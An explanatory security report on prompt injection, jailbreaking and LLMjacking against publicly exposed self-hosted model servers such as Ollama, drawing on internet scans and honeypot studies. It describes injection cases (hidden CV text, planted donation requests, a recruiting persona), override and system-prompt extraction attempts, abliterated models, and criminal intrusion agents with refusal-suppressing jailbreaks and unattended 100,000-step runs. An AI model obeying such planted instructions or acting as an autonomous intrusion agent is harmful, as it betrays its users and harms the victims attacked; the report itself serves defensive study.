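# Prompt injection and jailbreaking against exposed self-hosted language models

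## Self-hosted models, exposure and the kinds of attack

A self-hosted language model runs on hardware that its user owns or rents, rather than through the service of the company that trained it. Nearly all such models are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download, copy and alter them. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that companies and private users self-host for lower running costs, privacy and control.

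Self-hosting also removes the provider's oversight. A company that sells access to its model can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests and close accounts. *Silent Brothers*, a survey of self-hosted servers by the security researchers at SentinelLABS and the scanning firm Censys, observes that these mechanisms largely disappear once the weights circulate as files. The developer's safety training travels with the file, but a new owner can remove it. Elzer and colleagues describe "abliterated" models, in which someone has edited the weights so that the model stops refusing requests but keeps its core abilities.

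An inference server, such as Ollama, vLLM or llama.cpp, is a program that loads a model's weights and answers requests over a network interface. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides deployment software into engines that do the computation (vLLM, llama.cpp), frameworks that manage and serve models (Ollama), user interfaces such as Open WebUI, and developer tools. For security, the distinction between engines and frameworks matters less than the fact that both can listen on a network. A server is exposed when people its operator did not intend to serve can reach it from the public internet. According to SentinelLABS, Ollama answers only its own machine until someone changes one setting, yet Hou and colleagues found more than 300,000 publicly reachable services across these categories.

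### The path of a request

A hypothetical law firm of a dozen people rents a server with a graphics processor, runs an open-weight model on it under Ollama, and gives its staff a chat page. The program behind the chat page, called the front end, can search a store of client files and has an email tool that reads the firm's inbox and sends messages.

Suppose a lawyer asks when a client's lease expires. The front end begins its request to the model with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. These might be to answer from the files and to keep each client's information separate. The front end then searches the file store for relevant passages and adds the best matches, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Next it adds any earlier turns of the conversation, followed by the lawyer's question. It sends all of this to the inference server as one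 request, and the model generates a reply.

That text may be an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to send a message or open a file. Requesting tools this way is called tool calling. The front end or a program running alongside it, rather than the model, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as further input. A model that calls tools repeatedly to carry out a task is an agent. Some operators also run a guard model, a second model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not, but the law firm does not.

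According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), many weaknesses of such applications arise because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so the model can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

The client files and the email account are connected to the front end, not to Ollama. Elzer and colleagues list the functions of Ollama's interface as reporting on models, managing them, generating text and turning text into numerical vectors for search. None of these opens a document store or sends an email. SentinelLABS found that nearly half of the exposed Ollama hosts advertise tool calling. It rates tool calling combined with weak access controls as the most severe risk it saw. The advertisement shows that a model can write a request for a tool, but a scan from outside cannot show whether any program would carry out the request.

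### Three exposure situations

An open inference server takes requests from anyone. A stranger can connect to Ollama directly instead of through the chat page, which bypasses the front end's logins, checks and instructions.

Some applications have a public front end but keep the inference server closed. The law firm would be in this position if prospective clients could use the chat page but the server accepted connections only from the front end. A visitor would control only the question, and the front end would supply the rest of the request. Even so, SentinelLABS points out that an open RAG application may reveal internal plans or access keys in response to an ordinary question if its search covers them. The visitor doesn't have to trick the model, because the operator set no limit on who may search what.

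A server may be closed to outside connections and still take in outside content. The lawyers feed it web pages, incoming mail and contracts from the other side. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out early, in *Not what you've signed up for*, that someone who can plant text in personal files can reach even an offline model that searches them.

NIST classifies attackers by what they control, and its categories fit these situations fairly well. A public front end gives attackers query access, the ability to submit requests. A model that reads outside content gives them resource control, the ability to change what the model takes in. An open inference server gives them query access and, if callers can manage the models, a good part of model control. Anyone has model control over a private copy, so an attacker who learns which open-weight model the firm uses can download it and practice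 attacks on it.

A deployment can be in all three situations at once, and closing the inference server deals with only one of them.

### The kinds of attack

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce output its safety training or filters should prevent. Greshake and colleagues recall that soon after ChatGPT's release, users got past its filters by describing a hypothetical scenario in which the bot had no restrictions. These users bypassed the developer's rules without involving a third party.

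In direct prompt injection, the person using an application types text that overrides the instructions the operator placed before it. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside published examples in which a model told to translate a text obeyed it instead. Willison named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which data typed into a web form runs as a database command. Within days, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to repeat its instructions and threaten the president.

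Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. According to Pillar Security, a security company, both the 2025 list of risks from OWASP (a non-profit foundation for software security) and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks classify it that way. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, separates the two and reserves "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He argues that developers who confuse them ignore the danger, because they think a model that gives out a recipe for napalm embarrasses only its vendor. His distinction is more useful for self-hosted systems because a jailbreak needs only a model, while an injection needs an application with instructions worth overriding. One input can still do both, and NIST describes jailbreaks that override the system prompt.

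In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads, such as a document, web page, email or image, without ever touching the application. Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea in February 2023 and demonstrated it against Bing's chat and against applications they had built on GPT-4. Some of their attacks placed text in public for a search to retrieve. Others sent it straight to the victim, for instance by email, or relied on a user unknowingly pasting it in. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simpler example in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. Here, as is usual, the victim is the legitimate user.

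Ordinary software exploitation uses bugs in inference servers and front ends, without involving the model or a prompt. These bugs are fixed by patching the software. Hou and colleagues cite a flaw in Open WebUI that allowed arbitrary file uploads, which could let an attacker run commands on the machine.

LLMjacking is the use of someone else's model or model account without permission. The security company Sysdig coined the word. *LLMjacking*, by its researcher Brucato (2024), reported an attack that began with stolen cloud credentials, and Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* gives such credentials as the most common way in. Pillar Security extends the term to exposed self-hosted servers, where an intruder may need no credentials. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* describes a campaign in which criminals searched for unprotected endpoints, mainly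 self-hosted ones, and made money from them, partly by reselling access. LLMjacking and exfiltration, the movement of data to someone not entitled to it, both describe what the intruder gains, so they overlap with the other terms, which describe the method of attack.

It is hard to say how often each of these attacks happens. OWASP again put prompt injection first in the list it published in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP also conceded injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP argues that few clean cases reach a public database because teams work hard to fight injection. That may be right, and intruders may also have less need of injection while there are easier ways in.

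Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments and from honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what intruders do. Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or targets) on which an attack reaches its stated goal. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack was adaptive, meaning that its designers knew the defence it would face.

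### Why an open server may need no jailbreak

An operator's instructions usually don't constrain someone who calls an open inference server directly. At the law firm, the front end stores the system prompt and adds it to each request. A stranger who connects to the inference server writes the entire request, so he has no operator instructions to override and can make the system prompt as permissive as he likes or leave it out. Ollama lets an operator store a default system prompt with a model, but a system prompt sent by the caller replaces it.

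The caller may also be able to choose the model. According to Elzer and colleagues, Ollama requires no login by default and lets callers list, copy and delete installed models, download others, and create altered versions. A caller who can download an abliterated model has little reason to try to jailbreak one that refuses a request. Some operators have already removed the safety restrictions themselves. SentinelLABS found 201 hosts with a standard system prompt that does this, a count it regards as a lower bound.

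The remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusals, which are built into its weights. They still offer some protection where the server provides only one safety-trained model and callers can't change it. vLLM normally works this way, serving the model its operator started it with, so a caller who wants forbidden output needs a jailbreak.

The same weights are free to download, though, so anyone with suitable hardware could get the same text at home. The open server adds computing power that somebody else pays for and somebody else's internet address, which, as SentinelLABS notes, other services tend to trust when it belongs to a household. That is probably the whole attraction for an intruder who wants spam in bulk, and many requests for spam would not be refused anyway.

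### What each outsider can reach at the law firm

| Outsider | Within reach | Main kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who finds the inference server open | The processor's time; every installed model, to use, copy, replace or delete; any instructions stored with a model. Not the client files or the email tool | LLMjacking, software exploitation |
| A visitor to a public chat page | The question box and, through it, whatever files the front end searches and whatever tools it runs for visitors | Direct prompt injection, jailbreaks, flaws in the front end |
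| Someone who sends the firm a document or an email | Nothing at first. Once the model reads the text on a lawyer's behalf, the files and tools open to that lawyer | Indirect prompt injection |
| A thief with a lawyer's password | Everything that lawyer can see and do through the chat page | LLMjacking, plain theft of files |

The client files are out of the stranger's reach only while the server software is secure. A serious flaw in it could give the stranger access to the rest of the machine, where a small firm quite likely stores its files. A stranger who replaces the model does a different kind of damage, because the lawyers then keep asking questions of a model that someone else chose.

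Closing the server to the internet does not stop an attack that arrives in a document someone sends to the firm. Willison warns against any system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The law firm's system has all three, through its client files, incoming documents and email tool. He adds that vendors of hosted assistants have fixed most reported cases promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. A firm that has assembled its own system has no vendor to do this. It could use egress filtering, which limits the outside addresses a server may contact, but the filter would have to let the firm's own mail through.

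## How many servers are open, according to internet scans

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 175,108. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and how long they counted. On any one day in 2025 or 2026, between 7,500 and 25,000 Ollama hosts probably responded to requests from strangers, and some of those hosts were decoys.

### What a scan records

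A scanner tries to connect to many internet addresses and records which ones reply. Each address has 65,535 numbered ports on which a program can listen. Ollama has a default port, but an operator can choose another. The scanner stores each reply and compares it with a fingerprint, a set of features typical of one program. The fingerprints that Hou and colleagues compiled include the default port, words in the page title, response headers and the site's icon. Search engines such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys scan continuously and let people search the results, so many researchers query one of them instead of running their own scan.

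A matching fingerprint means only that a host is reachable and appears to run Ollama. A stricter test is to request its list of installed models. A server that returns the list without a login accepts requests from anyone. The strictest test is to send a prompt and see whether the server generates text. A server can return its list but fail this test if, for example, the list is empty or the machine is too slow to reply before the scanner times out. Sending prompts also uses the owner's hardware, which is presumably why few studies do it.

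Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), which is unrelated to Elzer and colleagues' similarly titled paper, shows how much the count depends on the test used. On one day in September 2025, the company found Ollama on 21,100 hosts. More than half were in a single Amazon network, where over 70% of the hosts ran 49 or more different services. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host ran more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots and excluded every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. It then asked every model listed on those hosts about its purpose and its prompt. About 1,500 of the hosts, or roughly one in seven, answered at least one question.

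Many of the answers were stock introductions, and the most common came from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A few were more revealing, including one that quoted scripture and several that described help with mental health.

The count of 10,600 may still include honeypots, because the cut-off at 45 services is rough. It would not have excluded the decoys that Elzer and colleagues ran in 2026, which offered only Ollama's interface.

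### Counts that accumulate over months

SentinelLABS and Censys counted every Ollama host they saw during 293 days of scanning, for a total of 175,108. They made 7.23 million observations in 130 countries. Of the hosts, 36% appeared exactly once and accounted for less than 1% of the observations. Another 13%, about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations.

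The 7.23 million observations over 293 days average about 24,700 a day. Each host visible on a day accounts for at least one observation that day, so on average at most one in seven of the 175,108 hosts was visible on a given day. The 23,000 regularly seen hosts averaged about 240 observations each. If the scan ran about once a day, that would fit servers that stayed up for most of the period.

Some of the hosts seen once may be servers that were open only briefly, and others may be the same machine under a new address. Scans usually identify a host by its internet address, which broadband providers often reassign. SentinelLABS places 56% of the hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home broadband, so reassignment could inflate the total considerably. SentinelLABS also doesn't mention removing suspected honeypots.

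A second long study, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li, Qiu and Sun, 2026), observed 152,137 endpoints over 362 days, according to Elzer and colleagues. This total is similar to the first study's but smaller, despite the longer period, so the two teams must differ in coverage or in how they define an endpoint.

Hosts that stay online are more useful than others to an intruder who wants free computing power. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 that were reachable 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models each, on average.

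It also found that 48% of hosts advertise tool calling, 22% image input, and 26% models trained to reason in steps. Ollama reports these capabilities for each model, so the percentages may reflect which models are popular more than what operators have built with them. Llama and Qwen2 were the most common model families throughout.

The 201 hosts with "uncensored" system prompts are about 0.1% of the total. A search of system prompts misses models whose weights have been changed to remove refusals, and Hou and colleagues found many Ollama servers with "uncensored" in a model's name in their own scans.

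### The 320,102 services in the FOFA index

Using FOFA, Hou and colleagues found 320,102 services built on 15 programs as of 20 April 2025, of which 155,423 were Ollama. Their 2025 preprint tested a random sample from each program to see how many services responded to requests without a login. The revised version, *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), used the same services but probed all of them instead of a sample, and it reports very different response rates. Both versions leave out two programs that lack a standard interface.

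| Program | Services found | Responded, 2025 sample | Responded, 2026 full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 80.5% | 14.7% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Jan | 28,445 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| NextChat | 25,883 | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 14.0% | 6.6% |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 11.2% | 5.7% |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 16.2% | 0.06% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 10.2% | 7.5% |
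| GPT4All | 2,572 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Text Generation Web UI | 2,051 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Llamafile | 39 | 80.6% | 10.2% |

The team chose its sample size with the standard formula *n* = *Z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*², where *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, *p* is the expected proportion and *e* is the acceptable margin of error. With *p* at 0.5, the most cautious choice, and *e* at 0.05, the formula gives 384. In the Ollama row, 309 of the 384 services in the preprint's sample responded, a proportion of 0.805. The standard error is the square root of 0.805 × 0.195 / 384, or about 0.020. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 76% to 84%.

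The published version has the same 309 responses but a sample of 877, which makes the rate 35.2%. It doesn't explain the change. The team also noticed that many of the responses were canned text with no real content. Without those, 134 remained, or 15.3%. The rate was similar, at 14.7%, when the team probed all 155,423 services.

The preprint's 4-point margin of error is arithmetically correct, but it covers only random sampling error. Using the wrong sample size and counting canned replies as answers mattered far more here. Gradio's count fell similarly, from 60 responses in a sample of 370 to 6 in the whole set of 9,729. The preprint mentions many error messages from Gradio and may have counted them as responses.

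The share of services that generated text changed the most between the preprint and the full probe. In the preprint, 220 of the 384 sampled Ollama services (57%) responded to a request for text. In the full probe, only about 300 of 155,423 did (0.19%), and the researchers have replaced the preprint's figure with this one.

The new figure may be too low, though. Ollama rejects a request for a model it doesn't have, and Censys avoided this by requesting models from each server's own list. Hou and colleagues do not describe how they chose which model to request. In the same probe, 22,503 services reported their version of Ollama but only 7,001 listed their models. A normal Ollama server does both for anyone who asks, so many of the services that didn't list models were probably either decoys with only part of the interface or servers that failed to answer in time.

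The 320,102 figure also counts services, and one machine can run several. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under a single domain name with only two internet addresses. Nine such domains, none belonging to a known AI provider, account for more than half of the llama.cpp services and nearly half of the ComfyUI ones. The team attributes this to automated hosting that copies one set-up many times. Pages that happen to match several fingerprints could produce the same pattern, although a manual check of samples found an average false-positive rate of 2.8%.

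### Reconciling the totals

Several smaller counts come from a single search or a short scan. TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reports that Cisco's security research group, Talos, found more than 1,100 Ollama servers with a quick Shodan search in 2025. Elzer and colleagues found nearly 20,000 through Shodan in 2026. Growth could explain part of the difference, but a broader search probably explains more, since Censys had already found 21,100 hosts in September 2025.

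LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 Ollama servers without a login in February 2026. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | Hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
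| Hou and colleagues | Index as of April 2025 | Indexed services that match the fingerprint | 155,423 |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days | Endpoints seen at least once | 152,137 |
| Hou and colleagues | Probe of the same index | Services that responded | 22,831 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Hosts that match the fingerprint | 21,100 |
| Elzer and colleagues | 2026 | Shodan search results | nearly 20,000 |
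| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers without a login | 12,269 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Hosts left after removing suspected honeypots | 10,600 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open servers | 7,675 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts that answered a prompt | 1,500 |
| Cisco Talos | 2025 | Results of one quick search | over 1,100 |

Two of the three largest numbers are running totals over most of a year. The third, 155,423, has a single date, but it is probably also a running total in effect, because an index can keep entries for servers that are no longer there. In the sample of 877, about 65% gave no reply and another 20% gave only a canned one. In the full probe, 22,831 servers responded, which is close to the number Censys saw in a day.

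Decoys may account for much of the rest. Only about a fifth of the indexed Ollama services used the default port, whereas Censys, after removing suspected honeypots, found most hosts on that port and a little over a quarter on others. Amazon's network was also the largest source of services in the FOFA data, with 88,257 across all programs. Censys suspected that hosts in Amazon's network with dozens of open ports were honeypots, and such a host appears in a list of services once for every port that looks like Ollama. Hou and colleagues suggest that the canned replies come from placeholders or defences against probing. They don't discuss decoys, which seem at least as likely.

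The one-off counts fall from 21,100 to 7,675 between September 2025 and November 2026, but they don't establish a trend because each comes from a different scanner with a different test. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reports a single company's comparison, in which the number of exposed AI tools of all kinds grew by more than 60% in nine months. Ollama is only one of those tools, so its own numbers could have fallen over that period.

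*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a similarly broad count by Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026. Only 2% had a login at the web-server level. The actual share of operators who use one is probably higher, because a login page can hide the features scanners use to recognise an AI server.

### Traces of strangers in the model lists

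Rapid7's scan is the most useful of the recent ones because it looked for signs that outsiders had already accessed the servers. When someone loads or creates a model on a server, the model's name appears in the server's model list. Rapid7 found names it interpreted as traces of outsiders on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%).

Cornelißen reports that the most common traces were marker names, found on 3,091 servers. Some of these names contained the server's own address. On 1,817 servers a model had come from a bare internet address, and on 1,721 from a free tunnel or a throwaway model store. These counts can overlap because a server can carry several kinds of trace. When a server fetches a model from a stranger's address, the stranger learns that the server accepts commands and can make outgoing connections.

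Another 1,190 servers listed three well-known commercial OpenAI and Anthropic models, which nobody can download. These are presumably small models under false names, but the servers might also be decoys built to attract intruders.

The 54.8% could be too low, because intruders can delete what they added and leave a clean list. It could also be too high, because an owner may have loaded an odd-looking model, and some markers may come from researchers who were only testing access. Some markers from June were still there in November, which suggests that the servers' owners don't often look at the list.

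On 55 servers, the names contained encoded file paths. They pointed to password files, environment variables (settings in which operators often keep access keys), Amazon cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. The technique resembles an old Ollama flaw that a later version fixed, but Rapid7 doesn't know which versions the servers were running. Somebody was after these files, but the paths don't show that anyone got them.

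Rapid7 found that 79% of the servers had at least one cloud model in their list of models. A cloud model is an entry that passes requests on to Ollama's own data centres. If the owner has signed in to an Ollama account on that server, a stranger could use the account and run up charges without exploiting any bug. Rapid7 sent no prompts to any model, so it could not tell how many servers were signed in. It also could not tell from the list who had added each entry.

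Embedding models, which turn text into numerical vectors for search, appeared on 28% of the servers. Rapid7 suspects that many of these servers support RAG systems that use internal documents. SentinelLABS draws a similar inference from hosts that pair a chat model with an embedding model. Both are reasonable guesses, but someone may install an embedding model just to try it out or use it on public text.

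### What a scan cannot show

It is hard to say whether the typical exposed server belongs to a company or a hobbyist, because an internet address rarely identifies the owner. SentinelLABS could not assign 19% of its hosts to a type of network, and for the rest it knew the network but usually not the customer. More than 210,000 services in the FOFA index had no domain name that might have helped identify the owner. LeakIX says its servers "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks", but the four hosting networks it names account for only a third of them. SentinelLABS places 56% of its hosts on telecom networks under one classification, while under another it places 32% on telecom or residential networks and 32% with large cloud companies.

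It is just as hard to tell from outside whether a host is connected to tools. SentinelLABS describes the 38% of hosts that advertise both text generation and tool calling as "wired to interface with external software", but the advertised capabilities don't show whether any external software is connected.

A scan of inference servers also misses the document stores behind the front ends. The best evidence on those stores comes from Open WebUI, which supports document search. Hou and colleagues probed all 37,242 Open WebUI services, and none responded to a request for its document functions made without a login. They did not try weak passwords or known bugs, however, and the result doesn't cover applications that people have built themselves.

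If the law firm left its inference server open, a scan would record the hosting company's network, a version number, and a list of models that includes a chat model and perhaps an embedding model. It would not show that the firm's documents are confidential or whether any had leaked. Finding out whether they had leaked would require the firm's own records, and LeakIX warns that Ollama does not log requests by default.

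## What intruders do, as seen by honeypots and in incident reports

Most strangers who find an open model server only ask it which models it has. Some then check that a model answers, and a few go on to use it, change it or run an attack tool on it. Researchers know this mainly from honeypots, which are decoy servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a decoy, so its operator can record everything that arrives without having to separate intruders from customers.

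### How a decoy model server works

Elzer and colleagues built a decoy called Ollure, which imitates Ollama's interface but has no model behind it. The simpler of its two versions gives every visitor the same list of models and the same reply to any prompt. The more elaborate version tracks each visitor until they have been inactive for 30 minutes. It adds the models they download to the list they see, and it answers common prompts by rule, for example by repeating a word or working out a sum. Both versions pause before replying, because an instant answer would reveal that they are decoys. The team copied the delays it measured on a real Ollama server, including the 52 to 54 seconds the server took to switch to a model that wasn't in memory.

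A decoy of this kind is cheap to run, and it is safe because nobody can make it write spam or execute a command. But it fails the tests some visitors use to check for a working model. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys run by Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection. The most common test was a riddle whose numbers changed every time, which would catch a server that gives canned answers. An intruder who gets a wrong answer presumably leaves before the decoy can record what they wanted the model for. Honeypots without a model therefore probably record too little serious use relative to first contacts.

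The way model servers work partly makes up for this. They keep no memory of a conversation between requests, so the visitor's software has to send the system prompt, all earlier turns and a description of every tool each time. A single request can therefore contain an intruder's entire set-up, even if the decoy never gives a useful reply (Zenity Labs, *Bring Your Own Agent*).

### Four decoys over 84 days

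Elzer and colleagues placed one decoy of each version with a cloud company in Frankfurt and one of each on a university network. From 29 June to 20 September 2026, the four decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. The totals below are sums of the team's counts for each function and each type of prompt.

| What the visitor did | Requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
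| Asked for the version, the list of models or details of a model | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Asked a model for text or vectors | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Of these: simple tests (sums, repeating or reversing text, greetings) | 41,914 | 14.4% |
| Of these: questions about the model or the system it runs on | 4,148 | 1.4% |
| Of these: requests for earlier messages | 138 | 0.05% |
| Of these: harmful requests, such as drug recipes | 19 | under 0.01% |
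| Of these: requests that offered the model tools | not counted, at most 2,841 | at most 1.0% |
| Tried to download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

These shares mostly reflect a few busy programs. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, while the median visitor sent two or three to any one decoy. The shares are different when counted by address. About 36% of addresses (1,013) called Ollama's main text-generation function, but only 45 tried to download a model.

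The table has no row for prompt injection because the team described the attempts but didn't count them. Some visitors told the model to ignore its instructions, used other languages or assigned it a role, often to learn its system prompt or to find passwords and file names on the machine. Most of these attempts are probably among the 4,148 questions about the model and its system, which also include ordinary questions about which model is running. Even if all 4,148 were attacks, they would make up only 1.4% of requests.

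A low figure makes sense for a bare inference server, where there is little to override. The team saw no indirect prompt injection, but Ollure reads no web pages or email, so attackers had nowhere to hide instructions.

The tool requests are harder to interpret. Some visitors sent the model descriptions of tools for reading and writing files, checking the weather or testing a network connection. Elzer and colleagues classify this as agent abuse. But with Ollama, the program that sends the request normally also runs the tools, so a visitor who offers a file-reading tool may just be running their own agent on someone else's model. Others may have hoped the server would open its own files for them.

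Most attempts to manage models were also tests. Of the 3,832 download requests, 2,232 used names that looked like probes, probably to find out whether the server would accept the command. Another 501 asked for abliterated models, yet the decoys received only 19 harmful prompts in 84 days. People who wanted an unrestricted model to write forbidden text would probably have sent more. Many of these visitors may have been preparing servers for later use or for someone else.

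In Frankfurt, the elaborate decoy received 3,593 download requests and the simple one 144, although nearly the same number of addresses sent them (32 and 29). The decoy's realism may explain the gap, since a program might continue to the next download once the previous one appears in the list, but a single persistent visitor could also have caused it.

Some visitors requested Ollama's cloud models, which can run up charges on the owner's account. About 9,600 requests for text, 17% of all requests to use a model, named a cloud model.

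A few dozen requests targeted the people who normally use the server. In 27 of them, visitors tried to plant an instruction that would make the model show its users a request for a Bitcoin donation. In 29, they tried to create a model under the name of an official one. Five requests contained a persona called Drakonchik, which would have steered conversations towards recruiting students and academics for a supposed AI research institute. Other visitors hid commands for cryptocurrency mining in a model's configuration or probed known flaws in the server software.

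### Who sends the test questions

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, found an even more lopsided pattern on its own Ollama honeypots. The honeypots recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, and two addresses produced 80,469 of those (88%) in eleven days. The two addresses worked through a list of more than 70 models from all the major developers and sent harmless questions. The most common message was a one-word greeting, sent 32,716 times, followed by a question about the number of American states, sent 27,778 times. GreyNoise thinks the sender wanted to learn which model was answering without setting off an alarm.

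It attributes this campaign to a professional criminal building a list of targets, because both addresses had a history of exploiting software flaws. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, interprets the same question more mildly, as a search for open models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them." He is a senior handler at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, and had seen the question in his own honeypot logs.

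Pillar Security's report *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* suggests that both are partly right. It links one of GreyNoise's two addresses, the source of 30,514 sessions, to the marketplace where the campaign resells access. The operators first test which servers work and how good their answers are. On this account, a greeting sent to a stranger's server is a check on whether access to it is worth reselling. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, attempts to exploit a server begin within hours after it appears in scan results.

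Some of the remaining traffic probably came from researchers. GreyNoise recorded a second campaign, from 62 addresses in 27 countries, that tried to make servers connect to an outside address. This is a standard way to confirm a flaw, and the company thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who are paid for reporting flaws. Elzer and colleagues also warn that their totals include traffic from legitimate scanners such as Shodan and Censys. Neither study can establish what share of visitors meant harm.

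Two other deployments provide a check on the volume of traffic. Elzer and colleagues describe HIVE-AI, a honeypot by Yáñez and Tobón (2026) that imitated five AI services at one site. Its developers mainly wanted to test a system for analysing attacks, so it offers little detail on what visitors did. The second deployment, Lenhard's network, is larger and more recent.

| Honeypot | Duration | Decoys | Requests | Addresses | Requests per decoy per day |
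|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | 84 days | 4 | 290,887 | 2,793 | 866 |
| HIVE-AI | 20 days | 1 site | 16,682 | 1,229 | 834 |
| Lenhard | four weeks | 14 | 426,832 | 11,312 | about 1,090 |

The close agreement in the last column is partly luck. The four Ollure decoys averaged between 244 and 1,859 requests a day, depending on where they were and how they responded.

The types of request are a better comparison. Lenhard classes 76.5% of his requests as inventory, which is close to the 79.4% at Ollure. These include checking the version and listing models. Attempts to use a model without permission made up 5.8% of Lenhard's requests. Jailbreaks and attempts to extract a system prompt made up 1.8% and came from only 32 addresses. This fits the expectation that callers of an open server seldom need a jailbreak.

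Only about 6% of the addresses in Lenhard's data requested text from a model, compared with at least 36% in Ollure's. This is probably because Ollure's totals include only requests to Ollama's own functions, while Lenhard's also include general scanners. These scanners try every machine they find, looking for password files (7.5% of all requests in Lenhard's data) or flaws in unrelated software such as WordPress (6.4%).

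### Attack tools that run on other people's models

An intruder who uses someone else's model gets free computing. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Symantec researchers, who point out that he also stays anonymous and avoids the account bans that a commercial provider would impose. These advantages matter most to people who use models for break-ins, and several security companies recorded such people at work during 2026.

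*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case that Clark's company, Sysdig, observed on 12 June. Someone had connected an automated intrusion tool to an open Ollama server so that the server's model would make the tool's decisions. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could reconstruct its design. The tool ran for about eight and a half hours, and two days later for another six and a half, from home internet connections in India.

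The tool's author kept rewriting and extending it during the first session, and Clark concludes that it was still under development. Every target was on a private network. Some were practice applications that the author had apparently set up himself, and others were in an address range used by a hacking-training site. Sysdig found no real victim, and Clark concedes that the tool could have a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission was illegal.

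The author's economic motive is clearer than their plans for the tool. The tool requested seven models from the server, including three commercial models that Ollama doesn't offer. Clark infers that the author had switched the tool from a paid service to a free one. A tool like this makes hundreds of requests per attack, so a free server with no request limit is useful. Clark says the server's owner would notice only a heavier load.

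In the summer of 2026, Symantec captured a more openly criminal tool on a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the operators sent the decoy their agent's complete instructions, apparently believing that a real model would carry them out. The agent was meant to find vulnerable machines, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Its instructions described about 74 tools and allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

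They also included a jailbreak meant to stop a commercial model from refusing, mainly by presenting the theft of passwords and access keys as ordinary software development. An agent that ran only on self-hosted models could avoid refusals by choosing a model without restrictions. But these operators also looked for AI gateways, which pass requests on to a company's paid accounts and may lead to a commercial model with its safety training intact. Nobody knows whether the jailbreak would have worked, because the decoy did not carry out the instructions.

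A day later, a request from another address delivered a hidden script for installing mining software, apparently written for servers that handle security cameras. The decoy didn't run that either. Symantec's evidence is therefore about the operators' intentions and preparations, and it includes no successful break-in. The researchers say that none of the techniques is new, but they worry that a single agent combines them, so its user needs less skill.

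Zenity Labs, the research group of an AI security company, caught three similar operators between March and May 2026. One told an autonomous testing agent to attack the website of a French auction house and repeatedly told it to retry. Another sent descriptions of 150 hacking tools but named no target. The third gave a coding agent a persona meant to suppress refusals, apparently for reverse-engineering websites, but had so far sent it only test greetings.

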